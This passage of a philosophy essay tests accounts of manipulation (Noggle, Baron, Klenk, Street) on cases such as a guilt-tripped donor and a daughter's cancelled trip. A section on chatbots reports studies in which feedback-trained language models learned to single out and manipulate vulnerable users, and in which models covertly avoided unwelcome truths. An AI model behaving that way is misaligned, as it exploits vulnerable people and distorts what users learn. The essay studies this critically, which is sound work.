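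Joan might not be a manipulator by Noggle's definition even if she understood her own motives perfectly. She thinks her relatives neglect her, so she may well think they ought to feel guilty about it. If she admitted to herself that she gave the gifts to make them feel guilty, she could still believe the guilt was deserved. She would then be in the same position as the sulking child who believes he is entitled to attention.

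Marcia Baron requires less of a manipulator. She thinks "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough. The person aims to get someone to do what she wants and is reckless about how she does it, but she need not be aware of having this aim. This fits Joan, who wants more attention and does not examine how her gifts are supposed to get it. It also fits Maria, who can be reckless about other people's feelings without having any view of what they ought to feel. Egon is confident rather than reckless, but he fits Baron's further suggestion that manipulativeness involves arrogance, including the assumption that other people's decisions are one's own to make.

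People can often recognise recklessness without knowing the right answer to the question someone is being reckless about. A judge who decides a case by tossing a coin is careless whichever verdict would have been correct. Similarly, if Irving never considers whether Tonya has anything to feel guilty about, and would have given the same speech to someone who had already donated everything she owned, he is reckless on any view of guilt. An observer can therefore judge him reckless without returning to the original problem of how much guilt would be fitting. This works only for people who don't ask the question, so it does not tell us what to think of an Irving who considers it carefully and gets an answer that Tonya rejects.

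Recklessness also doesn't explain every objection to sincere influence. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* discusses the heroine of the film *Amélie*, who secretly arranges other people's happiness, in one case by engineering a love affair between two people. If she believes that love would be ideal for them, Noggle's standard gives no reason to call her matchmaking manipulative, and she may take great care over it, so she need not be reckless. The paper still treats her behaviour as manipulative and objects that she has no grounds for presuming that they want her help. That objection concerns what the couple are willing to have happen to them, whether or not she is right that love would be ideal for them.

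### Whether the repairs bring moral facts back

Hanna proposes to replace the influencer's ideals with an objective standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that at least some manipulation consists in intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse, and that whether the target's mental states or reasons are faulty is an objective question. This standard handles most of Werner's cases. Egon manipulates people when he damages their thinking for his own purposes, whatever he considers ideal for them, and he does not manipulate them when he tells them the truth out of weakness.

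The proposal depends on moral facts more in some cases than in others. If a racist persuades his neighbours that the family next door is dangerous, ordinary facts about the family show whether the neighbours' fear is warranted. Ordinary facts can also show that the principal's tone makes it harder for the student to think. If his group really is powerful and hostile, some of her fear of it may be realistic. The principal's mistake is to think that she ought to defer to that group, and saying so is a moral judgement. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts can still make that judgement, but then has to explain whose attitudes it rests on. Tonya's case depends almost entirely on a moral judgement, because nobody disputes the facts about the famine. We cannot apply Hanna's standard to Tonya's guilt until someone establishes how much guilt is objectively right.

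Noggle's 2018 proposal, which reserves objective ideals for public policy, doesn't help with Egon or the principal, whose dealings with other people are mostly personal. It was meant for questions like the one in *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018), which considers health workers who influence patients' choices without giving them more or better information. For example, patients may be more likely to choose an operation if their surgeon says it has a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. A hospital that wants to regulate such descriptions can test which of them patients understand best without assuming any moral facts.

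A charity regulator may have to decide how guilty an advertisement can make people feel. The regulator could treat this limit as a convention, like a speed limit, and choose it by weighing complaints against donations. Looking for the objectively correct amount of guilt, by contrast, would assume moral facts. Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is good enough for identifying what governments should regulate. A conventional limit would determine what charities may do, but it would not settle whether Irving manipulated Tonya.

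Noggle's latest theory, the Mistake Account, defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake (Noggle 2025, *Manipulation*). Tricks cause people to adopt faulty mental states, such as false beliefs or unfitting emotions. Pressure causes a different mistake, *akrasia*, or acting against one's own better judgement. A parent makes this mistake when she thinks her son should not have a new phone but buys him one because she can't stand another evening of nagging.

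The account of pressure assumes no moral facts, because it measures the parent's choice against her own judgement. But it applies only if she acts against that judgement. If she calmly decides that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, she makes no mistake, although many people would still say her son manipulated her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubts about whether pressure generally works through akrasia, and about whether the badness of a mistake can explain why people experience manipulation as a violation.

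The account of trickery depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. False beliefs are mistakes on any view of ethics, so Egon manipulates his colleague when he lies about the meeting. It is harder to say which emotions are mistakes. Werner observes that Noggle's theory seems neutral about whose perspective identifies the mistake. He adds that Noggle introduced the theory in 2020 as an extension of his earlier account, which may mean that he still has the influencer's perspective in mind. If so, the sincere principal still does not manipulate his student by making her afraid. If the target's perspective is used instead, the standard is different, and an influencer may not know whether he is manipulating anyone. If neither perspective is the standard, some further truth must determine which emotions are mistaken. To apply the theory to Tonya, an observer would first have to determine whether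 her guilt was a mistake, which is what she and Irving were arguing about.

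## Whether a trained AI system has ideals that it could depart from

Suppose Tonya discusses her holiday with a chatbot instead of Irving, and after an hour she feels so guilty that she gives her savings to famine relief. Everything the chatbot told her was true. To apply Noggle's standard, an observer would need to know how guilty the chatbot thought she should feel. Irving had an opinion about that, even if he kept it to himself, but it isn't obvious that the chatbot had one.

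A chatbot can have an opinion in the relevant sense without being conscious. If it reliably treats some reactions as right for a user and others as wrong, an observer could compare its influence with that pattern.

### What the standard requires of a system

Noggle's standard requires three things of an influencer.

1. It has a view of what is ideal for this particular target.
2. It endorses that view.
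3. It intends to move the target away from what the view recommends.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a large amount of human writing to continue text. That writing contains many opinions about guilt, so the model can generate descriptions of what a fundraiser, a Stoic or Tonya's mother would think appropriate. An actor can voice all of these opinions without agreeing with any, which is why the second requirement matters. One way to check for endorsement is to see whether the same view shapes the system's replies when nobody has asked for it, and when the user would prefer a different one.

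Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, separate two claims about the third requirement. The general claim is that manipulators must be capable of forming intentions. Baron supports it by pointing out that it would sound strange to apologise for having manipulated a friend without meaning to or realising it. The specific claim is that the intention must have a certain content. Noggle accepts this claim. If he is right, a system might intend to book flights and repair software and still be unable to manipulate anyone.

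Whether a system meets these requirements depends partly on its training. After a model has learned from text, developers usually optimize it further by scoring many of its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score is the user's approval or the time she spends talking, the model can improve by learning to predict what Tonya will feel, and so what will please her or keep her talking. But nothing in the score rewards having a view about what she ought to feel.

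A system with only such predictions would be like Maria, who has no opinion about what is ideal for other people. Training might instead produce a system with something like the opinion that users are in their best condition when they approve of it, and that system would resemble Egon. On Noggle's standard, neither kind of system could manipulate people by winning their approval.

Most chatbots go through several kinds of training, and one trained on a mixture could meet all three requirements. Suppose one part of the training leaves a chatbot with a settled tendency to treat mild unease as the right response to distant suffering, while another part rewards long conversations. If the chatbot deliberately makes Tonya miserable about such suffering because misery keeps her talking, it leads her away from the response it treats as right, much as Irving did when he earned a commission.

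### Training for user feedback

In an early study, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Further safety training helped in some settings but led to subtler misbehaviour in others.

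Most people would call this manipulation, but on Noggle's standard it depends on whether the models had any view of what was good for the vulnerable users. The targeting shows that the models had learned which users would reward which behavior, but they could have learned that without such a view.

More recently, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 commercial models from ten providers choose which of two questions to answer and then answer it. All 20 avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. A high level of "uncomfortable truth" lowered a question's rating by 310 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. With a gap that large, a model would choose an otherwise similar question about six times in seven. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because a model that avoids a question never has to flatter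 anyone in its answer.

The models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately on the labels. Still, the pattern suggests that they are sensitive to what users want to hear, as one would expect after training for approval. They also preferred questions they could answer very helpfully and avoided questions where an answer might do harm. Those preferences fit a concern for users at least as well as a concern for users' approval.

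### Four places to look for a system's ideals

An observer who wants to know what a system considers ideal can ask it, watch what it chooses, examine its internal states, or find out what its designers wanted.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, mostly asked. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models say which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers put each pair in both orders and then checked whether a single scale of value could account for the answers. In the statistical model that they fitted, each outcome has an average value μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

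Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the system should choose outcome 1 about 84% of the time.

The larger the language model, the better such a scale predicted its choices. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the researchers note that its answers to direct questions may deny such preferences.

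Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this ranking came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but when they added "No preference" as a middle option, it chose that for every pair. They also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys and changed only the format, for instance by listing the options in reverse order. This often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between the answers of people in two countries.

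The two sets of results about human lives are compatible. GPT-4o treated the lives as equal when it could, and leaned in a consistent direction when it had to choose. But a consistent way of breaking ties is probably not an ideal. If Irving had to choose whether Tonya should feel guilt at 4 or 5 out of 10, and always chose 5, it would not follow that he thought 4 was too little.

How stable a model's values look depends partly on where it can answer neutrally. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models answer neutrally when they ranked values in the abstract brought their rankings closer to their forced choices in concrete scenarios, because weak preferences dropped out. When models could answer neutrally in the scenarios, many kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation between their rankings and their choices fell to about zero or below. "Depends" may be a sensible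 answer to a question about Tonya's guilt, but a system that always gives that answer has no ideal for her that it could depart from.

Choices with consequences are better evidence than answers to questions, because a system can describe a value that doesn't affect what it does. Wang and colleagues therefore had each model carry out the tasks it chose. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, as Mazeika and colleagues had found with hypothetical outcomes. However, these were mostly preferences about work, such as for shorter versions of tedious tasks, or for technical jobs over jobs in real estate. All 20 models tended to avoid some kinds of question, including requests for ethical judgements, so their choices would probably reveal little about how guilty Tonya should feel.

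*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) varied the expected return and risk of investments and found that models also chose consistently among them. The order of the models' preferences was relatively stable, but the intensity was not. To apply Noggle's standard, an observer needs to know whether the system ranks the guilt it is trying to produce as worse for Tonya than the guilt she would otherwise feel, but not how much worse. The instability appeared only when a model was nearly indifferent between two options, and in those cases an accusation of manipulation would be weak anyway.

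Even a stable ranking may not motivate a system to do anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first worked out how seven models ranked outcomes, and could predict 94.4% of the choices they had held back for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of other language models compared the texts without seeing the promises. Texts written for a favoured outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that were not ties, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead told the models to try hard, their texts won 76.8%.

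This is good evidence that a ranking need not work as an incentive, but weaker evidence that the models have no ideals. A conscientious translator does equally good work whoever profits from it, and may still have firm views about what her readers ought to know. Other results suggest that some values affect behaviour. When Zhou and Ackerman promised to fund something harmful, the models wrote worse texts, which won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no promise. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models gave their highest-ranked answer more than 60% of the time.

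Researchers can also examine a system's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes, simple statistical models that try to read a quantity from this activity, to predict how much a language model valued each outcome. The probes were more accurate for larger models, so the activity carries information about value. But a language model also needs information about what other people value, if only to predict what they will write. A probe that found a particular level of guilt represented during Tonya's conversation might have found Irving's opinion or Tonya's, rather than the system's. To show that the system endorses that level, researchers would have to alter the representation and test whether this changes how the system treats users.

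The designers' intentions are often the easiest to discover, because companies publish them, but training does not always achieve them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Older Claude models that were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in a test where the models themselves faced fictional dilemmas. Training on cases resembling the test also raised the score, but it did not improve the results of separate audits. The advice training seems to have given the models something they could apply elsewhere, as one would expect of a value. However, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations.

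Systems can also acquire preferences that nobody intended. Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious tasks, yet the models avoid them. And if the designers' ideals counted as the system's own, accidents would be hard to describe. Suppose a company wants its users to be calm but mistakenly trains a chatbot that frightens them. The fear departs from the company's ideal, but nobody at the company is trying to cause it.

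A system's choices across many different situations are the best of the four guides to what it endorses, and the other three are useful as checks. But to show whether a system has ideals for its users, the choices would have to concern them. A researcher could ask a chatbot, in a separate conversation, how guilty someone in Tonya's position ought to feel, and compare the answer with the guilt it encourages when talking to her. If the two differed in the same direction under many wordings, the chatbot would probably be departing from a view of its own. None of the experiments above makes this comparison, so they support the claim that some systems have stable preferences but don't establish that any system has ideals for the people it talks to.

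### Influence without ideals or intentions

Some philosophers would conclude that the chatbot did not manipulate Tonya if it has no view of how guilty she should feel, or never intended to lead her away from that view. Sven Nyholm, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), compares the position that technology is a tool, and that only the people who use it can manipulate anyone, to the slogan "guns don't kill people, people do." Nyholm doubts the extreme version of this position, since a self-driving car pursues a goal without constant supervision and so is a kind of agent. But he thinks that no technology of the time could act on moral reasons or be held responsible, as a manipulator can.

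This position works well when someone uses a chatbot to manipulate another person, as Iago used the handkerchief, but less well when the influence has no single author. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, describe an argument by Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt about systems that maximise engagement, such as those that select posts on social media. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt think that the resulting manipulation emerges from the whole arrangement, much as collective action does, and that nobody can trace it to any individual's intentions. If manipulation always requires an individual who intends it, the kind they describe cannot exist.

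At the other extreme, Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey hold that a technology has deceived people if interacting with it leaves them with false ideas, whatever anyone intended. An observer can apply this test without assuming moral facts. But it would count a user who misreads a clear answer as deceived, and it does not help with Tonya, who has no false beliefs.

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson treat the question of whether machines can manipulate as partly a choice about language. According to Jongepier and Klenk's summary of their chapter, people might speak as if machines could manipulate, even if this is not literally true, or they might ask what purpose the concept serves and revise it so that machines really can. The answer may depend on the purpose. Whether a chatbot intended anything hardly matters if people call it manipulative to warn others, but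 if they want to assign blame, they still have to work out who is responsible.

Nyholm combines two intermediate positions. He holds first that technology can influence people in a "manipulation-like" way. A social robot that seems to love its owner may deceive him, pressure him and play on his needs, which Baron considers the main forms of manipulation, but it lacks the kind of agency that would make this a vice. He also holds that people and machines can manipulate as a team. Even if the machine does most of the manipulating, people design it, monitor it, update it and decide whether to keep using it.

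If we treat the machine as part of a team, we can apply Noggle's standard to what the human members think is ideal for users. The standard may still give no verdict, because those people may have no opinion. A manager who looks only at how long users stay, for example, may never have considered how users ought to feel, and the team would then resemble Maria as much as the machine alone did.

Klenk's account of manipulation as negligence was designed to cover influencers who do not aim to give anyone faulty attitudes. *Interpersonal Manipulation* discusses a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment, but only because this will get her elected. She does not lead them into error, and they respond reasonably to what she says. Klenk still counts her as manipulative, because she did not choose her method for its potential to reveal reasons to them.

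The chatbot might be in a similar position. Suppose it gave Tonya accurate facts about famine because, during training, accurate facts earned high ratings from people like her. The facts gave her reasons, but the chatbot didn't use them because they did. The same is true of almost every answer from a system trained on ratings, including the best ones, so Klenk's account might classify all such systems as manipulative. The classification is more plausible if it depends on what the raters rewarded. Raters select for what Klenk wants if they favour an answer because it helps them see the relevant considerations, but not if they favour whatever they enjoyed. An observer can investigate what the raters rewarded without deciding how guilty Tonya should feel.

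However, a system without intentions may not have any grounds for choosing a method. Klenk gives a different account for that case in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022). He distinguishes manipulating from being manipulated, and argues that an injustice explains the behaviour of people who are manipulated. Since an injustice need not involve anyone's intentions, technology without intentions can manipulate people. But an observer has to identify an injustice before applying this account, so someone who doubts that there are moral facts would first need an account of injustice that doesn't assume them.

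The designers, unlike the chatbot, clearly have intentions and can be careless. Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen, whose chapter Jongepier and Klenk also summarise, argue that designers of commercial websites and apps are typically indifferent to what users are trying to achieve, and that this is worrying even when the two sides' aims happen to coincide. Such indifference is close to the recklessness Baron describes. Ordinary facts can establish it, such as what the developer rewarded, whether it tested the system with vulnerable users, and what it did about the results. Williams and colleagues published their experiment in 2024, so a developer who has since trained a chatbot on users' approval without checking whether it targets vulnerable people can hardly say that the danger was unforeseeable.

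A developer might also test a chatbot thoroughly and correct every problem it finds, so that nobody is negligent, and still release one that leaves Tonya with guilt she later rejects. If the chatbot has no view of what she ought to feel, the obvious place to look for a standard is Tonya's own values.

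## Testing influence by the target's own reflective standpoint

A chatbot may have no view of how guilty Tonya should feel about her holiday, but Tonya has values that bear on the matter. She may think that anyone who can easily save a life ought to do it, or that a person who gives to charity every month has done her share. Noggle considered judging influence by the target's ideals but rejected the idea. Werner reports that Alexander Fischer and Christian Illies mistook it for Noggle's own view and complained that he left it unclear whether he meant the ideals a target has or the ideals she should have. If he meant the opinions Tonya happens to hold, she cannot be wrong about how guilty she should feel, and Irving could not remind her of something she had overlooked. If he meant the opinions she ought to hold, someone has to say what makes them right.

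Sharon Street's Humean constructivism is a middle position. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from the values she already has, given the facts. Tonya could be mistaken about what follows, but whether she is depends only on her own values and ordinary facts.

### What Street means by a reason

Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's 2008 definition of a reason. A fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is one "withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of" her other judgements about reasons. Street means this as an account of what reasons consist in, so those judgements don't have to match any further fact. If Tonya judges that a beach's quietness is a reason to go there, then it is a reason for her as long as that judgement holds up against everything else she counts as a reason, such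 as the chance to meet people.

A handout for a Harvard seminar, *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), reconstructs what Street means by "withstands scrutiny". Suppose a traveller says that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately, that she knows a plane is the only way, and that she has no reason whatever to board one. Street holds that nobody can think all of this at once in full awareness. The traveller would not really be judging that she has a reason to get to Rome, because accepting the necessary means is part of making that judgement. If she does make the judgement but doesn't know that a plane is the only way, she is still committed to the necessary means, whatever they turn out to be. By her own standards she has a reason to board a plane, even if she would deny it.

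When a person's judgements conflict, Street gives priority to whichever is more deeply the person's own, which depends on how strongly they hold it and how close it lies to the centre of their whole web of judgements. Beth, for example, thinks she has conclusive reason to eat the bowl of chili in front of her, and also conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She doesn't know that the chili contains peanuts, to which she has a fatal allergy. A long life matters to many of her other aims and the chili to hardly any, so by this rule she ought to leave the chili.

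The handout objects that this rule is itself a normative assumption. Street replies that the question is about Beth's reasons, and that Beth's strongest and most central values are, in an important sense, who Beth is. The handout answers that we need a further normative intuition to get from who Beth is to what she has reason to do. This seems right, but it is a bigger problem for Street's attempt to explain all reasons without presupposing any than for a test of manipulation. An observer who gives priority to Beth's deepest values assumes something about whose values count, but nothing about how much guilt anyone ought to feel.

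Street has also said that a normative claim is true if it is entailed from within the practical point of view, the standpoint of someone who takes some things to be good or worth doing. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, try to make "entailed" precise. They borrow Street's example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else and sees no reason to buy a calculator. They note that when Ann deliberates, she thinks about grass and calculators, not about herself. Her standpoint therefore entails an intention, "to buy a calculator", rather than a statement about her reasons. The entailment is strict if she buys a calculator in every possible situation in which her beliefs are true and she carries out her plans. Few everyday choices meet this standard. Someone who wants to get to Amarillo could walk, hitchhike or take the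 bus, so nothing strictly entails driving there. Schwartz and Velasco allow a looser sense in which driving follows if it ranks above every alternative by the person's own values, including convenience and safety.

### From reasons to influence

Street's theory is about reasons, and using it to test for manipulation extends it. The extension is useful because it can clarify definitions of manipulation that refer to reasons. Massimo Renzo, for example, holds that a manipulator intentionally gets someone either to fail to do what she has reason to do, or to do it for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that such definitions are hard to evaluate until someone specifies which reasons they concern, since philosophers distinguish objective, subjective, moral, prudential and several other kinds. One could answer that they are the reasons that follow from the target's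 own standpoint. The test must also cover feelings, so it assumes that people have standards for when guilt or fear is warranted as well as for what is worth doing.

1. List the target's values that bear on the matter, as they stood before the influence began, and note how strongly and centrally she holds each one.
2. Add the relevant non-moral facts, including any that she doesn't know.
3. Work out what she has reason to believe, want, feel and do. Where her values conflict, the deeper ones prevail.
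4. Ask whether the influence leaves her further from that result than she would otherwise have been. If it does, it is manipulative.

The second step departs from Schwartz and Velasco, who start from a person's plans and beliefs. A test of manipulation has to start from the facts, because the manipulator may have planted the beliefs. If the test used Othello's belief that Desdemona is unfaithful, his jealousy might well follow from his own values, and Iago would not count as having led him astray.

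Tonya's complaint that she had nothing to feel guilty about now has a definite meaning. If she believes that people who can easily save a life ought to do so, but had avoided thinking about famine, Irving brought her closer to her own standpoint. If she believes that her monthly donations are enough, and this belief holds up against her other values, he led her away from it. She and Irving could investigate which is true without agreeing about ethics.

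Tonya is not the final authority on the answer. Sankaran (2014), in *Two Essays on Constructivism*, notes that on Street's view a person can have reasons that neither she nor anyone else is aware of. He also sees a difficulty, because if Tonya's own opinion decided what followed from her values, she could never be mistaken about it, but if a fact independent of anyone's standpoint decided it, Street would have to accept the realism she rejects. Sankaran's solution is that the content of a person's judgements comes from the community she deliberates with. On his view, if Tonya says that she owes help to anyone in desperate need, she can't exempt foreigners simply by deciding that "anyone" excludes them.

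### Janice and the trip to Brazil

In Barnhill's guilt-trip example, Mike objects to the cost of his daughter Janice's holiday in Brazil, but he spends a weekend telling her how frightened her parents will be. She feels so guilty that she cancels. If we judge influence by the target's own standpoint, whether Mike manipulates Janice depends on what she values, not on whether he considers so much guilt unwarranted. Barnhill doesn't specify what Janice values.

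Suppose Janice thinks grown children owe their parents reassurance but not obedience. Her parents' worry gives her a reason to phone home every evening, and perhaps to feel a little uneasy. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, her values might support guilt at about 2, but her guilt is at 8 after the weekend. Mike has moved her away from her own standpoint, even if he sincerely thinks a daughter who frightens her mother should feel terrible.

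Now suppose that Janice is in debt and cares more about getting out of it than about any holiday, but hasn't added up what the trip will cost. By her own values, she should cancel, and Mike would have helped her by showing her the total, much as someone would help Beth by mentioning the peanuts. Instead, he got her to cancel out of guilt that her values don't support. This brought her action closer to her standpoint but moved her feelings further from it. It is Renzo's case of someone who does what she has reason to do for the wrong reason, and it shows why the test has to be applied to each attitude separately. Checking only whether Janice was better off by her own standards would miss the manipulation.

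In a third version, Janice believes deeply that a daughter should never cause her parents avoidable distress. If her parents really will be sick with fear, her guilt follows from her own values, and Mike does not manipulate her by producing it. He still misleads her if he exaggerates their fear, or if he doesn't mention that he is really worried about the money and she would consider that relevant. In either case, he moves her further from accurate beliefs about things that matter by her own standards.

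Barnhill observes that Janice might be fully aware of what her father, Mike, is doing while he does it. This standard lets her compare her guilt with her own values on the spot, an advantage over Noggle's, which would require her to find out what Mike secretly thought. It also makes sense of her resentment, since he turned her away from things she cares about. But it gives Mike less reason to stop. The Harvard handout points out that one person can judge that another has conclusive reason to do something without the other having any reason to do it. Irving's opinion of what Tonya ought to do therefore gives her no reason to do it, which seems right, but it follows in the same way that Janice's opinion gives Mike no reason. On Street's view, he has a reason to respect her standpoint only if that follows from his own values, and it might not follow from Egon's.

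The case that Barnhill pairs with the guilt trip is harder for the standard. Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike tells her that this was wrong and that she should return the money, and she feels guilty and does so. Barnhill doesn't regard this as manipulation, because Mike considers the guilt appropriate. On the target's-standpoint standard, the answer depends on Janice's own views. Most embezzlers think stealing is wrong, at least when other people do it, so the guilt follows easily from what they already believe. But if Janice consistently thinks that stealing from companies is acceptable, the standard implies that Mike manipulates her by openly telling her what he believes, which few people would accept.

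### What an influencer can know

Noggle objected that influencers don't know their targets' ideals, so under a target-based standard they could never tell whether they were manipulating anyone. Replacing the target's stated ideals with her reflective standpoint makes this problem worse, because even the target may not know what follows from her values. Manne points out that Noggle's own standard leaves targets equally ignorant, but this doesn't fully answer him. As Werner notes, being able to avoid manipulating others might seem more important than being able to blame manipulators afterwards.

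The objection is weaker when the influencer knows the target well. Mike has known Janice all her life, and he chose her parents' fear as his theme because he knew what would work on her. An influencer who doesn't know what someone values can often ask. The objection is much stronger for a charity that shows the same film to a million strangers, since the film may move some viewers closer to their own standpoints and others further from theirs.

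One reply to Noggle is to distinguish being manipulated from acting manipulatively. Barnhill calls "manipulation" a success term, because manipulating someone requires actually affecting them, and notes that Noggle described only the attempt. Janice's standpoint could then determine whether she has been manipulated, while Mike's state of mind determines whether he acted manipulatively. People already distinguish misinforming from lying in this way. A doctor who mistakenly reads out the wrong test result misinforms a patient without lying to her, and the patient needs the right result whatever the doctor intended.

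As it stands, this reply is too broad. If a friend sincerely but wrongly warns Janice of an epidemic in Brazil, her fear will be further from what the facts and her values support, but nobody would say that he had manipulated her. Being manipulated must require more than being led astray, and the obvious candidate is some fault in the influencer. So even on this reply, we cannot judge whether the target was manipulated without considering the influencer's mind.

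Another reply judges influence by the influencer's beliefs about the target's standpoint. Mike acts manipulatively if he tries to move Janice away from what he thinks follows from her own values. Mike can know what he thinks, so this restores what Noggle wanted. Werner objected to this kind of test only because it abandons the influencer's own ideals, and that objection doesn't apply to someone who has already given up those ideals as the standard.

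This reply deals much better with selfish people than Noggle's standard does. Egon thinks others are in their ideal condition when they serve him, but he knows that his colleague wants credit for her own work. He is therefore knowingly leading her away from what she values when he lies to her about the meeting, but not when he weakens and tells her the truth. Maria has no opinion about what is ideal for other people, but she may have accurate beliefs about what they care about, which is enough to make her a manipulator. The condescending principal probably knows that his student would rather think for herself.

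The two replies work best together. Suppose Mike wrongly believes that Janice puts her parents' peace of mind above everything, and he truthfully describes their fear to remind her of it. He leads her astray without acting manipulatively, but once she explains herself, he has no excuse for doing it again. Neither reply covers the influencer who never wonders what his target values. Baron's idea of recklessness fits him, and is easier to apply here than to Irving's views about guilt, because what Janice cares about is an ordinary fact that Mike could have discovered.

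### Submissive and guilt-ridden targets

Werner also objects, citing the philosopher Thomas Hill, that a standard based on the target would miss manipulators who exploit someone already irrationally guilt-ridden or submissive. Guilt trips are a good example, since Barnhill says they work on weaknesses such as a tendency to feel too much guilt, low self-esteem or mere tender-heartedness.

A weakness of this kind is usually a disposition, though, not a value. A woman who feels guilty whenever anyone sighs may know that most of the sighs have nothing to do with her. Mike would then be exploiting a tendency that she herself considers excessive, and the test easily identifies this. Submissive people often defer because they believe that others know better or would otherwise abandon them. The second step corrects such beliefs where they are false. Street's rule about depth also helps, because someone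 who thinks she must always give way may care even more about her health or her children, and giving way may harm both.

The remaining case is a person whose submissiveness is coherent. Suppose Janice knows all the facts, has reflected at length, and still holds that her father's wishes outweigh everything else in her life. Guilt at defying him then follows from her values, and Mike can make her feel it over a whim. The standard counts this as non-manipulative, but Mike has little need to manipulate her, since he only has to say that he would rather she stayed at home. If he also invents dangers in Brazil, he is misleading her. His asking seems objectionable because it takes advantage of her, and "exploitation" may be a better word for that. The case looks different if Mike spent twenty years teaching her to defer to him, because his influence then produced the values by which she approves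 of it.

### Talking Caligula out of cruelty

Guardo notes that, on a Humean view, the perfectly consistent Caligula has conclusive reason to torture others for fun. Suppose Caligula also makes no factual mistakes, and Irving describes the victims' pain to him as vividly as he described the famine to Tonya, until Caligula is overcome with pity and frees his prisoners. The target's-standpoint standard implies that Irving has manipulated him, but that a courtier who later revives Caligula's taste for torture has not.

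Irving cannot defend his plea by saying that he pointed out a reason Caligula had missed. By hypothesis, Caligula already knew how much his victims suffered, and their suffering gave him a reason to continue. The plea must have worked by changing what Caligula valued.

Humean constructivists can soften this result by separating whether Irving manipulated Caligula from whether he was wrong to do so. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's feelings to find a bomb may be manipulating him and still be right to do it. Similarly, people who hate torture can approve of Irving's plea because of their own values, without claiming that Caligula's values support it. This position is consistent, but anyone who takes it must accept that an honest and open appeal to pity was manipulation. Many people would find that harder to accept than calling the interrogator manipulative.

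Street responds to such characters by looking more closely at what they would have to be like. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, by Levy, recounts her example of an anorexic who values a trim figure more than her life, has no illusions about the facts, and has no deeper commitment that makes this seem stupid to her. Street suggests that if long talks confirmed all this, we might say to her, "Go for it." That is hard to accept even about a person who harms only herself, and harder still about Caligula, who harms others.

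A better defence is that people like Caligula are extremely rare. Guardo quotes Street's view that similarities in people's reasons depend on contingent similarities in their starting points, and therefore on a shared human nature. Actual tyrants tend to believe falsehoods about the people they persecute, and they also love some people and want others to admire them. An appeal to pity may well bring such a tyrant closer to what follows from his values as a whole. But on this defence, whether moral persuasion is innocent still depends on luck, and the defence fails for the coherent embezzler, who is much easier to imagine than a coherent Caligula. Kantian constructivists would instead deny that a coherent standpoint could approve of torture.

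Beliefs raise a milder form of the same problem, because Street extends her constructivism to reasons for belief. Guardo imagines Shannon, who usually accepts what the evidence makes very likely but thinks she should not when the conclusion would make her severely depressed. By her own standpoint, a friend who patiently talks her into such a conclusion leads her astray, even though it is probably true. Some patients do ask their doctors not to tell them how long they have to live, so this is less absurd than it sounds. Still, it makes truth an ideal for a target's beliefs only so far as her own values make it one. Iago still counts as a manipulator on this view, because Othello wants to know the truth about Desdemona.

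### People whose values settle nothing

A standpoint can also give no answer. In Levy's example, you judge that you ought to have something for lunch, and the café offers soup and salad. You judge that you should order the soup and also that you should order the salad, although you know you can't have both. Levy stresses that you aren't merely wavering, because you hold both judgements. Street regards judgements in such direct conflict as no judgements at all, and here neither is deeper than the other. It seems to follow that you have no reason to order either dish, however tasty and filling they are.

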